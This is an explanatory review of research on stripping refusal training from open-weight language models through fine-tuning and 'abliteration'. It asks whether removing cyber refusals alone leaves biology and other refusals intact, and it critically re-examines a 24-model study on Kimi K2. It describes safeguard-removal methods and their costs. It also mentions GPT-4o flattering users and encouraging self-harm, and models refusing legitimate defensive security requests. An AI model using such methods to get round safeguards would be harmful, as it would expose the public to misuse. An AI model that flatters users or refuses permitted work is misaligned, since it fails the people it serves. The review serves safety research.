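# Removing safety guardrails from open-weight AI models, and whether removing one category leaves the others intact

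## Refusal training, open weights and the question of categories

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which fragment of a word should come next. It does this using billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model only through a website or a paid connection, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of them come without the training code and data that the term implies.

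Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can alter a model until it stops refusing. It is less clear whether someone can remove the refusals on one subject, such as cyberattacks, without affecting those on biological weapons and other harms.

The answer matters more as open-weight models improve. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate that the best of them trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Developers also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million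 times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to assess the worst harm an open-weight model could do after someone maliciously retrains it.

### What refusal training changes

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a model. In it, the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of word fragments and picks up most of its knowledge, including whatever the collection held about viruses, explosives and software flaws. A shorter stage then turns the model into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers, has people rate its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The model learns to refuse dangerous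 requests if the examples include polite refusals of such requests and the raters reward refusing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this refusal training and describes it as the industry's main protection against misuse.

Refusal training changes when a model answers much more than it changes what the model knows, and it deletes nothing the model learned in pretraining. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared small Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training, and found that the two versions differed mainly in the first few words of their answers. The safety-trained Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests. In the version without safety training, starting the answer with a refusing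 phrase cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A few opening words could thus reproduce much of the effect of safety training without changing what the model knew.

### Three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Refusal behavior is a safeguard stored in the model's weights, so every downloaded copy includes it, and anyone who can change the weights can change it.

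Data filtering also acts on the weights, but earlier. The developer removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. A model altered to stop refusing still cannot provide facts it never learned, although a determined user can try to teach it the missing material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists drawbacks including the expense of sorting text on the scale of the web, sorting errors and damage to the quality of the remaining text.

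A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters outside the model. It can pass each request and answer through a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, and block whatever the classifier flags. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the two errors its engineers try to balance: blocking harmless questions and missing harmful ones. A company that controls access can also offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

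Whoever hosts a model runs its filters, so a user who holds the weights can switch them off. The developer may publish a filter with the model, but Casper and colleagues call disabling it trivial. The UK AI Security Institute notes that such filters still help against accidents and unskilled misuse. Against someone who means to misuse an open-weight model, the only safeguards left are refusals and training-data filtering, and most developers have relied on refusals.

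### Fine-tuning and weight editing, 2023 to 2024

People alter weights in two main ways. One is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. It has many ordinary uses, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Developers also use it to teach models to refuse requests, so it makes sense that more fine-tuning can remove those refusals. In 2023, researchers were surprised by how little this took.

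Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 harmful test requests in 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share with the worst grade. Before fine-tuning, a small Llama 2 model got that grade on 0.3% of the requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share to 50%, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, went from 1.8% to 88.8% after ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless everyday instructions also raised the share, to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a user can weaken refusals without meaning to.

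In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to the most capable version of Llama 2 for under $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). They measured the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The original model declined 744 of 783 requests (95%), and the altered one declined 5 (0.6%). Scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed.

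Weight editing changes a model's weights by direct calculation, without further training. It became a standard way to remove refusals after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model reads a request, its internal activity takes the form of long lists of numbers, each of which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. In 13 open-weight models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, the researchers averaged the points for harmful requests and the points for harmless ones, and took the line from one average to the other as the refusal direction. Erasing this direction from a model's activity largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. The researchers then recalculated the weights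 so that the model could no longer produce activity along this direction, a technique its users now call abliteration.

These results are dated. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are far weaker than the models of late 2026, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since corrected the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. It reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, which share a common core. The basic finding, that refusals trained into the weights can be removed cheaply, has held up, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as a defining risk of open-weight models.

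### Two questions about categories

Most of this early work tested whether refusals as a whole could be removed. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) point out in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* that the 2024 study of the refusal direction reported one overall result for each model, without a breakdown by subject. Breaking results down by subject raises two questions, which require different experiments.

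The first question is whether an edit aimed at one category affects only that category. Selective removal means removing refusals in one harm category while keeping them in others, and spillover means any change in refusals outside the target category. To test for spillover, an experimenter has to target one category and measure refusals in all of them before and after the edit. The second question is whether refusals in some categories survive a general removal better than others. To test this, the experimenter removes refusals without targeting a category and looks for those that remain.

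Knowing whether one category of refusals can be removed selectively tells us little about which refusals survive less targeted changes, and vice versa. A model might lose every refusal under a crude general removal and still allow a careful edit that removes only its cyber refusals. It might also keep its biology refusals under light general fine-tuning, yet lose some of them whenever someone tries to remove its cyber refusals. A security company that needs a model for authorised attacks on its clients' systems would want selective removal. A developer worried about the altered copies already in circulation would care more about which refusals survive in them.

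The 2023 experiments mostly test whether refusals survive in some categories after a model is altered, and their results appear to conflict. In the model altered by Lermen and colleagues, no category kept more than two refusals, hacking included. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless datasets, refusals weakened more in some categories than in others, and the order recurred too often to be chance. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest, in both models and with every dataset. The researchers suggested that either the safety training or the pretraining text might have covered the categories unequally, but they left the matter open. The strength of the alteration probably explains much of the conflict, because categories cannot differ much once refusal rates are near zero in all of them.

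Lermen and colleagues found only a hint that removing refusals in some categories also removes them in others. They tested 103 requests about copyright, a subject absent from their fine-tuning examples. With these included, the overall refusal rate was 1.9%, which implies that about a dozen of the copyright requests were refused. However, the fine-tuning examples covered seven broad categories, so the result does not show what a narrow edit would do.

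Comparisons across studies also need some care, because each test set defines its own harm categories. "Malware" in one set and "hacking" in another overlap only partly, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Why cyber and biology

Researchers usually compare cyber with biology because both can lead to grave harm but the requests look very different. Many cyber requests are legitimate. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a user might ask in order to fix the flaws or to exploit them. Models that judge requests by their wording therefore refuse some defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2% of requests from a sanctioned defensive competition. So security professionals have a good reason to want cyber refusals removed, and Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work at a security company, give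 this reason for their research.

Cyber skill also overlaps with ordinary programming. A programmer who understands how an error lets an outsider take over a computer knows how to prevent it and is partway to exploiting it. A developer can hardly filter such knowledge out of the training data and still sell a good coding assistant. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the capabilities for which the value of data filtering is still an open question, whereas several groups have used filtering to reduce what models know about biological risks. Harmful and legitimate uses overlap in biology too, but to a lesser degree. For example, a question about the weak points in a country's plans against biological attack could come from an official, a student or an attacker.

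People therefore have the most reason to remove cyber refusals, which are often the only cyber safeguard in the weights. If removing them also removed refusals about biological weapons, a security company could produce a far more dangerous model than it intended, and might publish it without checking.

### Refusing, complying and helping

Compliance means answering a harmful request instead of refusing it. The answer may still be wrong or unusable. To see why this matters, suppose someone edits a model to remove its cyber refusals, and a tester gives it 100 harmful cyber requests and 100 harmful biology requests before and after the edit. Experts then read every answer.

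| Invented test of 100 requests each | Refused | Off the point or garbled | Complied | Complied and gave useful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, before the edit | 90 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Cyber, after the edit | 10 | 15 | 75 | 50 |
| Biology, before the edit | 95 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Biology, after the edit | 40 | 20 | 40 | 2 |

The edit also reduced refusals in biology, from 95 to 40. But 20 of the responses that were not refusals didn't answer the request, so compliance rose by 37 requests rather than 55. The number of useful answers rose only from 0 to 2. The developer may have filtered biology out of the training data, or the model may never have been very good at it. Someone who saw only the refusal rate would conclude that the edit had made the model dangerous in biology. Counting only useful answers would miss the loss of refusals, which could matter a great deal in a more knowledgeable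 model.

Studies mix these measures. The simplest method counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used it, but because it doesn't measure whether a response is coherent or harmful, they also had a second model judge each response for harmful content and reported the two scores separately. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 responses from their altered model and added the refusals that the phrase search had missed. Qi and colleagues used five-point harmfulness grades from GPT-4, which may give a high grade to confident instructions that would fail in practice.

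Other tests measure knowledge. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber subjects, with a separate score for each. A high score means the model has expert knowledge of the field. It does not show whether the model would refuse an openly harmful request, or whether its knowledge would be enough to help someone carry out an attack.

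## Evidence from inside models on whether refusals share one mechanism

Researchers have searched inside models for the weights and internal activity that produce refusals, and have asked whether these are the same for every subject. There are two main accounts. According to the one-mechanism account, the same machinery produces refusals of dangerous requests about malware and about biological viruses. Disabling it to remove cyber refusals would also remove biology refusals, so selective removal should fail. According to the many-parts account, refusals on different subjects depend on at least partly different weights, so someone who finds the part responsible for cyber refusals could remove it with little effect on the others.

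An intermediate possibility is that a model detects different kinds of harm with different parts, all of which trigger the same final refusal step. Editing that step would remove refusals on every subject, but disabling only the part that detects harmful cyber requests might leave other refusals intact. Finding a shared mechanism therefore does not rule out selective removal.

### Shared weights behind harmful answers

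The strongest evidence of a mechanism shared across subjects comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, April 2026), which studies how models write harmful answers once they have stopped refusing. The researchers used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 32 billion. They collected harmful answers from copies of these models that no longer refused, and estimated how much each weight contributed to producing those answers. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model.

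An automated grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that were both willing and specific. Scores fell sharply in all three models, even when the researchers prevented the models from refusing. In that case, the models often produced incoherent text. General ability changed little, and instruction following dropped the most.

To see whether harm categories share these weights, the researchers picked weights using answers from one category, removed them, and tested the model on another. The categories were malware, physical harm, hate speech, adult content and privacy violations. The researchers excluded any example that also belonged to the test category, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when testing on privacy violations. Removing the weights picked from malware answers substantially reduced harmful answers about physical harm, hate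 speech and adult content, and the effect carried over between almost all pairs of categories. The weights picked for malware and physical harm also overlapped substantially, while those for harmful categories and trivia questions barely overlapped.

This is good evidence that models write harmful answers on different subjects with some of the same weights, but weaker evidence about whether refusals share one mechanism. The same study found that refusing and producing harmful answers depend on largely separate weights, and that damaging either ability left the other intact. A model could therefore have one mechanism for writing harmful answers and several for refusing to write them. The study also did not test biology.

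### Strengthening refusals in one category at a time

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, made models more likely to refuse, instead of removing refusals. They used six Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights and five categories: crime, hate, sexual content, health and legal. The last two cover medical and legal advice that a model is not qualified to give. For each category, they located the components that contributed most to the difference between refusing and complying, then changed only the weights in those components, less than 5% of the model.

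In the Llama 3.1 model, the components for any two categories overlapped heavily. On average, 57% of the components selected for either category were selected for both, compared with about 11% for two random selections of the same size. The researchers also tested the edited models on 440 requests from a separate test set. The table gives the refusal rates, in percent, for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights. Each column after the first two gives the rates after an edit aimed at one category.

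| Test requests | Before editing | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual content edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.5 | 86.8 | 77.0 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Crime | 63.9 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Hate and related | 65.0 | 92.5 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| Health | 10.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Legal and related | 30.0 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
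| Sexual and related | 70.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 |

Every edit raised refusals in every category, and the targeted category did not always gain the most. The health edit raised health refusals from 10% to 50%, but the edit for sexual content raised them to 70%. The health figures are all multiples of ten, which suggests that they rest on about ten requests, so this difference may be due to chance. The general rise is too large and consistent to be explained that way. The edited models also continued to answer harmless requests. In the researchers' main test, the crime edit raised Gemma's refusals of these only from 0.4% to 2.8%. The method therefore raises refusals of harmful requests in general, without isolating the targeted category.

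These results fit the one-mechanism account, but the spillover could have other causes. Kasliwal and colleagues trained the models on stock refusal phrases, which may have made them more likely to open with such a phrase on any subject. The choice of which components to edit also mattered less than one might expect. Editing the components of Gemma that had scored lowest for relevance still raised its refusals of hateful requests from 64.6% to 87%, compared with 91% for the proper edit. The choice made more difference in Llama 3.1, about 20 percentage points on average.

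### More than one refusal direction

Much of the early support for the one-mechanism account came from the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that this direction is one of many. They used a computer search, rather than a comparison of averages, to find directions that met two conditions. Adding more of a direction had to make the model refuse more, and erasing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

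The search covered Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, it found regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone built from up to five perpendicular directions, and combining these in any positive amounts gives another direction that controls refusal.

A model can have several refusal directions without having several refusal mechanisms. The researchers found that erasing one direction could weaken another that was perpendicular to it, because later calculations in the model mix the two. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the other's strength unchanged throughout the model. Several directions met this stricter test, although each additional one had less effect on refusals. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, erasing several of these directions together removed more refusals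 than erasing one, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in different ways.

The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found may not correspond to different subjects, however. The researchers searched for each direction using the same mixed collection of harmful requests and did not break the results down by harm category. The directions could be backups, each supporting refusals on all subjects, including malware and viruses. Backups would make refusals harder to remove, but would not make it easier to remove them for one category alone.

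In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared two kinds of refusal in the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model: refusals of requests for harmful content, and refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Each kind had its own direction, and the two directions were about 75 degrees apart. The researchers then switched off the internal features most closely tied to one kind or the other.

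| Refusal rate in Gemma 2 (%) | Harmful content | Questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful-content features off | 55 | 100 |
| Features for questions about the model off | 95 | 35 |

By this count, which relied on stock phrases, either kind of refusal could be weakened with little effect on the other. But another AI model also judged the responses to questions about the edited model, and by its ratings the edit had mostly turned refusals into evasions. Formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, while evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%. After the edit, only two of the 20 responses (10%) were neither.

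Khindkar and Povarova repeated the experiment closer to the end of the model's processing. There, switching off the harmful-content features made the model more compliant on questions about itself as well, as it would if separate parts of the model led to a common final step.

The study gives little evidence on whether models treat cyber and biology requests differently, because it grouped hacking and phishing with chemical weapons and illegal drugs in a single category of harmful content. A model may well treat a question about nerve gas differently from one about its own instructions, but that does not show that it treats nerve gas differently from hacking.

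### Different directions, similar behaviour

The directions that Khindkar and Povarova found affect how the model refuses as well as whether it does. When they added the harmful-content direction while the model was answering questions about itself, it still refused, but it used terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" about four times as often (10.4 per 100 word fragments, up from 2.6).

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern in three models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights. It covers 11 kinds of refusal, from crime and hate speech to requests too incomplete to answer. The directions for the different kinds were distinct, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and 93% for harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, with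 some leading to moral objections and others to professional disclaimers or expressions of confusion.

To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many recurring features. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a longer list specific to particular subjects or styles. Two directions can therefore differ in their specialised features and still have much the same effect because they share the core.

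Removing refusals gave less uniform results than adding them. In one test, the researchers erased a single direction and counted how many refusals of harmful requests disappeared across all subjects. Erasing the direction for crime removed 48% of them in a Qwen model, 39% in Llama 3 and 14% in Gemma 2. Erasing the direction for hate speech removed 7%, 19% and less than 1%, respectively. Erasing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87%. The low figures for crime and hate speech are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which erasing a general safety direction made refusals collapse across the safety categories. The models in that test still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

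Pushing a model toward refusal along almost any relevant direction seems to activate the shared core, but erasing a direction that belongs to one subject may leave much of that core in place. An experiment that strengthens refusals, like that of Kasliwal and colleagues, may therefore overstate how far the effects of a removal would spread.

### Recognising harm and refusing

If models recognise harm in one place and refuse in another, different categories of harm could share a refusal mechanism even if they are recognised separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that recognition and refusal are separate. The researchers examined a model's activity when it had read the last word of a request and again just before it began to answer. They focused on the model's mistakes, such as harmful requests that it went on to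 answer. The model's activity for these requests at first resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but by the later point it resembled the activity for requests that the model was about to answer.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They gave Llama and Qwen models a harmless request, followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. The models had to reply "Certainly" or "No", and normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally did not, even though it makes models refuse harmless requests. So a model can refuse a request without classifying it as harmful.

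Removing a model's refusals also leaves much of its ability to recognize harm intact. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their internal harmfulness signal. The researchers used this signal to detect dangerous requests. On requests that used persuasion to get around refusals, the detector was right 75% of the time in a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. Anyone running an open-weight model could switch off such a detector, like any other filter. *HARC* (2026) instead proposes training that ties the harmfulness and refusal signals together.

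It is less clear whether the harmfulness signal is divided by subject. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) investigated what triggers refusal in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model whose developer has published copies from successive stages of training. The model learned to make moral distinctions during pretraining, but its refusal direction came largely from later training. On a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the final refusal direction scored only 0.155 against its closest counterpart in the pretrained model.

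Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between 42 matched pairs of requests. Refusal depended on a general signal of harm rather than on the wider range of moral distinctions the model used to judge right and wrong. A single signal would favour the one-mechanism account, since any edit that blocked it would affect refusals on every subject. However, the experiment did not compare subjects, and other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1, refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content. In gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning could lead the model either to refuse or to comply.

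### How training shapes refusal

Some of these differences may come from how developers teach models to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied this in an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights. Many refusals in safety training data begin with the same words. Because these examples all push the model's internal activity toward the same opening, refusals end up concentrated along a few directions.

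Labunets measured the concentration with a quantity called stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a large share of the variation. For the opening words in the training data, the stable rank is 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of refusals that start with the most common opening. The stable rank is therefore 1 if every refusal starts with "I'm", and 10 if refusals are split equally among ten openings. In the fine-tuning experiments, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank inside the model. More varied openings also made it harder to remove refusals by erasing a single direction, which suggests that varying the openings could be a defence.

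Refusals about malware and about viruses may share a direction partly because developers taught the model to begin both in the same way, a reason that has little to do with harm. If so, whether refusals share one mechanism could vary between developers. If a model learned different wording for each subject, its refusals might be more separable, though Labunets did not test this.

In their April 2026 study of harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. In the early versions, they could reduce harmful answers without much damage to other abilities, but mainly by making the model refuse more. They could impair harmful answers beyond that only after the stage in which the model learned to prefer good answers over bad ones. This suggests that neither account of refusal describes a fixed property of language models.

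### From internal structure to behaviour

Internal differences between categories do not show that someone could remove one category of refusals and keep the rest. Later calculations may combine signals that start out separate, as Wollschläger and colleagues saw with perpendicular directions. Very different sets of weights can also support the same behaviour, so a researcher who compared only the weights might wrongly infer unrelated mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of choosing weights whose removal makes Llama 3.1 stop refusing. The two sets had only 0.02% of their weights in common, yet removing either had similar effects.

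Even if categories share a refusal mechanism, removing refusals in one may not remove them in the others. Suppose that cyber and biology requests activate the same mechanism, but biology requests activate it more strongly. An edit that weakened the mechanism slightly could then end most cyber refusals while biology refusals continued, which would look like selective removal. A stronger edit would end both. Telling this apart from truly selective removal requires testing the edited model's behaviour in each category at more than one edit strength, and none of these studies did this for cyber and biology.

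Most of the models are also small. The largest has 32 billion weights, about a quarter as many as gpt-oss-120b, and most have between 1 billion and 14 billion. Size seems to matter, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models supported more refusal directions than smaller ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* leaves open whether directions that act alike in its models would have different effects in models with 70 billion weights or more.

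## The 24-model experiment on removing cyber refusals alone

In a study published in July 2026, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin tested selective removal directly. They edited 24 open-weight models to remove only their cyber refusals, then measured the effect on refusals in other categories. Their headline result is for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Before the edit, Kimi K2 refused every harmful cyber request in one of their tests. Afterwards it refused 7% of them, while its refusal rates in the other categories ranged from 44% to 100%.

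The researchers argue that safety training treats all forbidden subjects alike, whatever the potential harm, and so hinders authorised security work. They conclude that standard methods can remove cyber refusals "without compromising other ethical boundaries". Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In Kimi K2, the edit removed many more cyber refusals than other refusals, but it did remove some refusals of chemical, biological and other requests. Across all 24 models, the edit was barely selective on average.

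### The models, the edit and the tests

The models came from nine developers and had between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion weights. Fifteen were dense models, which use all their weights for every word fragment. The other nine were mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each fragment. Kimi K2, for example, uses about 32 billion of its 1 trillion weights at a time.

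The researchers used abliteration, but derived the refusal direction only from harmful cybersecurity requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues had used many kinds of harmful requests. The resulting direction should capture whatever is particular to cyber refusals, but it will also capture anything they share with other refusals, so erasing it could still affect every category. The researchers applied the edit to each model at six intensities, and the whole study took no more than 600 GPU hours.

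The experiment measured refusals with two sets of requests. The researchers' own set has six categories, including cybersecurity, violence and illegal goods, but none for biology. The second set, which they built from public benchmarks, includes chemical and biological harm as a single category of 50 requests. A response counted as a refusal if it matched any of 31 text patterns.

### What happened to Kimi K2

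The table shows the main results for Kimi K2. The second row gives the non-cyber category that lost the most refusals in the researchers' own set.

| Test set | Category | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | Cyber | 100 | 7 | 93 |
| Researchers' own | Worst-affected other category | 100 | 44 | 56 |
| Public benchmarks | Cyber | 88 | 51 | 37 |
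| Public benchmarks | Chemical and biological | 100 | 88 | 12 |

Cyber refusals fell furthest in both tests, which is evidence that the edit was selective. But it was much less effective on the public benchmarks, where Kimi K2 still refused about half of the cyber requests. In the researchers' own set, the edit also affected four of the five other categories, whose refusal rates ended between 44% and 88%, while the fifth stayed at 100%.

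The 7% figure for cyber requests and the 88% figure for chemical and biological requests come from different tests, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between the two subjects. The 7% comes from the set without a biological category. On the benchmark set, the only test that covered both subjects, the figures were 51% for cyber requests and 88% for chemical and biological requests.

Public claims about the work go beyond the data. In social media posts from February 2026, titled *The prevailing assumption in LLM abliteration research*, crackenagi announced a trillion-parameter model with a cyber refusal rate of 0% and no detectable loss of safety in other categories. The July paper reports neither result, though the posts may describe a different version of the edit. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, later wrote that targeted removal "has now been demonstrated at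 trillion-parameter scale on Kimi K2", without mentioning that the model also lost refusals in other categories.

### Measuring selectivity

The researchers put the selectivity of the Kimi K2 edit at 13-fold, but the 7% and 44% in their test differ by a factor of about 6, and the falls in those two categories, 93 and 56 points, differ by a factor of 1.7. The next table gives the ratio for several reasonable comparisons.

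| Comparison | Cyber | Other category | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals left in Kimi K2, own set (%) | 7 | 44 | 6.3 |
| Fall in Kimi K2, own set (points) | 93 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Refusals left in Kimi K2, benchmark set (%) | 51 | 88 | 1.7 |
| Fall in Kimi K2, benchmark set (points) | 37 | 12 | 3.1 |
| Mean fall in all 24 models (points) | 15.5 | 13.3 | 1.2 |

The first two rows compare cyber with the worst-affected category in the researchers' own set, and the last three compare it with chemical and biological requests. Dividing 88% by 7% gives about 13, but 88% was among the better results outside cyber, so that figure leaves out the category that fell to 44%.

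Ratios of remaining refusals are also unstable when one of the rates is close to zero. If the edited Kimi K2 had refused 1% of cyber requests instead of 7%, the first ratio in the table would have risen from 6 to 44, even with the same refusal rate in the other category. The fall in each category's refusal rate is more informative about spillover than any ratio.

By that measure, the edit weakened chemical and biological refusals almost as much as cyber refusals on average, with a difference of 2.2 points. The average includes models in which the edit hardly worked, so it may understate what the method can do in a suitable model. But Kimi K2 is the only strong example of selective removal in the study, and the researchers found it by testing 24 models.

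Even the Kimi K2 result might reflect a general weakening of refusals. Before the edit, the model refused 88% of cyber requests in the benchmark set and 100% of chemical and biological ones, so its cyber refusals may already have been weaker. The researchers' own set cannot rule this out, because a model can refuse every request in two categories and still be closer to answering those in one of them.

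An edit aimed at a different category would help separate the two explanations, because general weakening should again affect cyber refusals most. *RepIt* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports such an edit, which suppressed refusals in a high-hazard category and left refusals in other categories largely intact.

### Chemical and biological requests

A refusal rate of 88% on 50 requests means that Kimi K2 refused 44 of them after the edit. With so few requests, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range as

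(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of requests and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.88 and *n* = 50, this comes to 0.853 ± 0.091, or about 76% to 94%. So if the researchers had tested a very large number of similar requests, the edited model might have refused as few as three in four or as many as 19 in 20.

The edit probably weakened chemical and biological refusals in Kimi K2, because the fall from 100% is unlikely to be pure chance. If the edit had made no difference and responses merely varied from one run to the next, the six changed responses would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and the probability of all six changing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The mean fall of 13.3 points across the 24 models makes chance an even less likely explanation. The experiment measured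 the size of the effect in Kimi K2 only roughly.

The effect on refusals about biological weapons is unclear because the category combines biology and chemistry, and all six lost refusals could have been about just one of them. The requests could also differ widely in how dangerous they are. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse would want to know which six refusals disappeared, but can't tell from a percentage.

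The starting figure of 100% also depends on the requests. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models a set of 631 requests to design toxin proteins. Kimi K2, accessed through a paid connection and possibly a different release, refused 0.2%. Twenty of the models refused fewer than 5%. Quan and colleagues attribute the low refusal rates to safety training that teaches models to recognise dangerous wording but not to judge whether a protein sequence is dangerous. An unaltered Kimi K2 could therefore refuse every request in one biological test and almost none in another. An edit would have almost no refusals to remove on the toxin-design requests.

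### Why the two tests disagree

Cyber refusals fell by 93 points on the researchers' own set and by 37 on the benchmark set. Hadetskyi and colleagues offer a likely reason for the gap. They noticed that an edited model complied most readily with requests similar to those they had used to find the refusal direction, and less readily as the similarity decreased. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of a general rule.

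The researchers' examples leaned towards offensive exercises common in hacking competitions. If the cyber requests in their own set resemble these examples more closely than the benchmark requests do, the edit should work better on their set. The researchers warn that it might also work differently on defensive security, forensics or threat intelligence, which their examples did not specifically cover. The edit may therefore have mainly removed refusals of a certain style of cyber request, rather than cyber refusals as a whole.

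An edit that affects only requests close to its examples should leave distant subjects alone, which would make selective removal easier. But the same narrowness would leave a security company with a model that still refuses much of the company's ordinary work. The company might then widen the set of examples or strengthen the edit, and either step could increase the effect on other subjects. Hadetskyi and colleagues did not systematically test edits stronger than those they report.

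They also point out that selectivity depends on how one defines the categories and how far apart they are. An edit aimed at hacking could look precise when tested against hate speech, but much less precise if the test also includes online fraud. Neither test would show much about how the edit affects refusals on biology.

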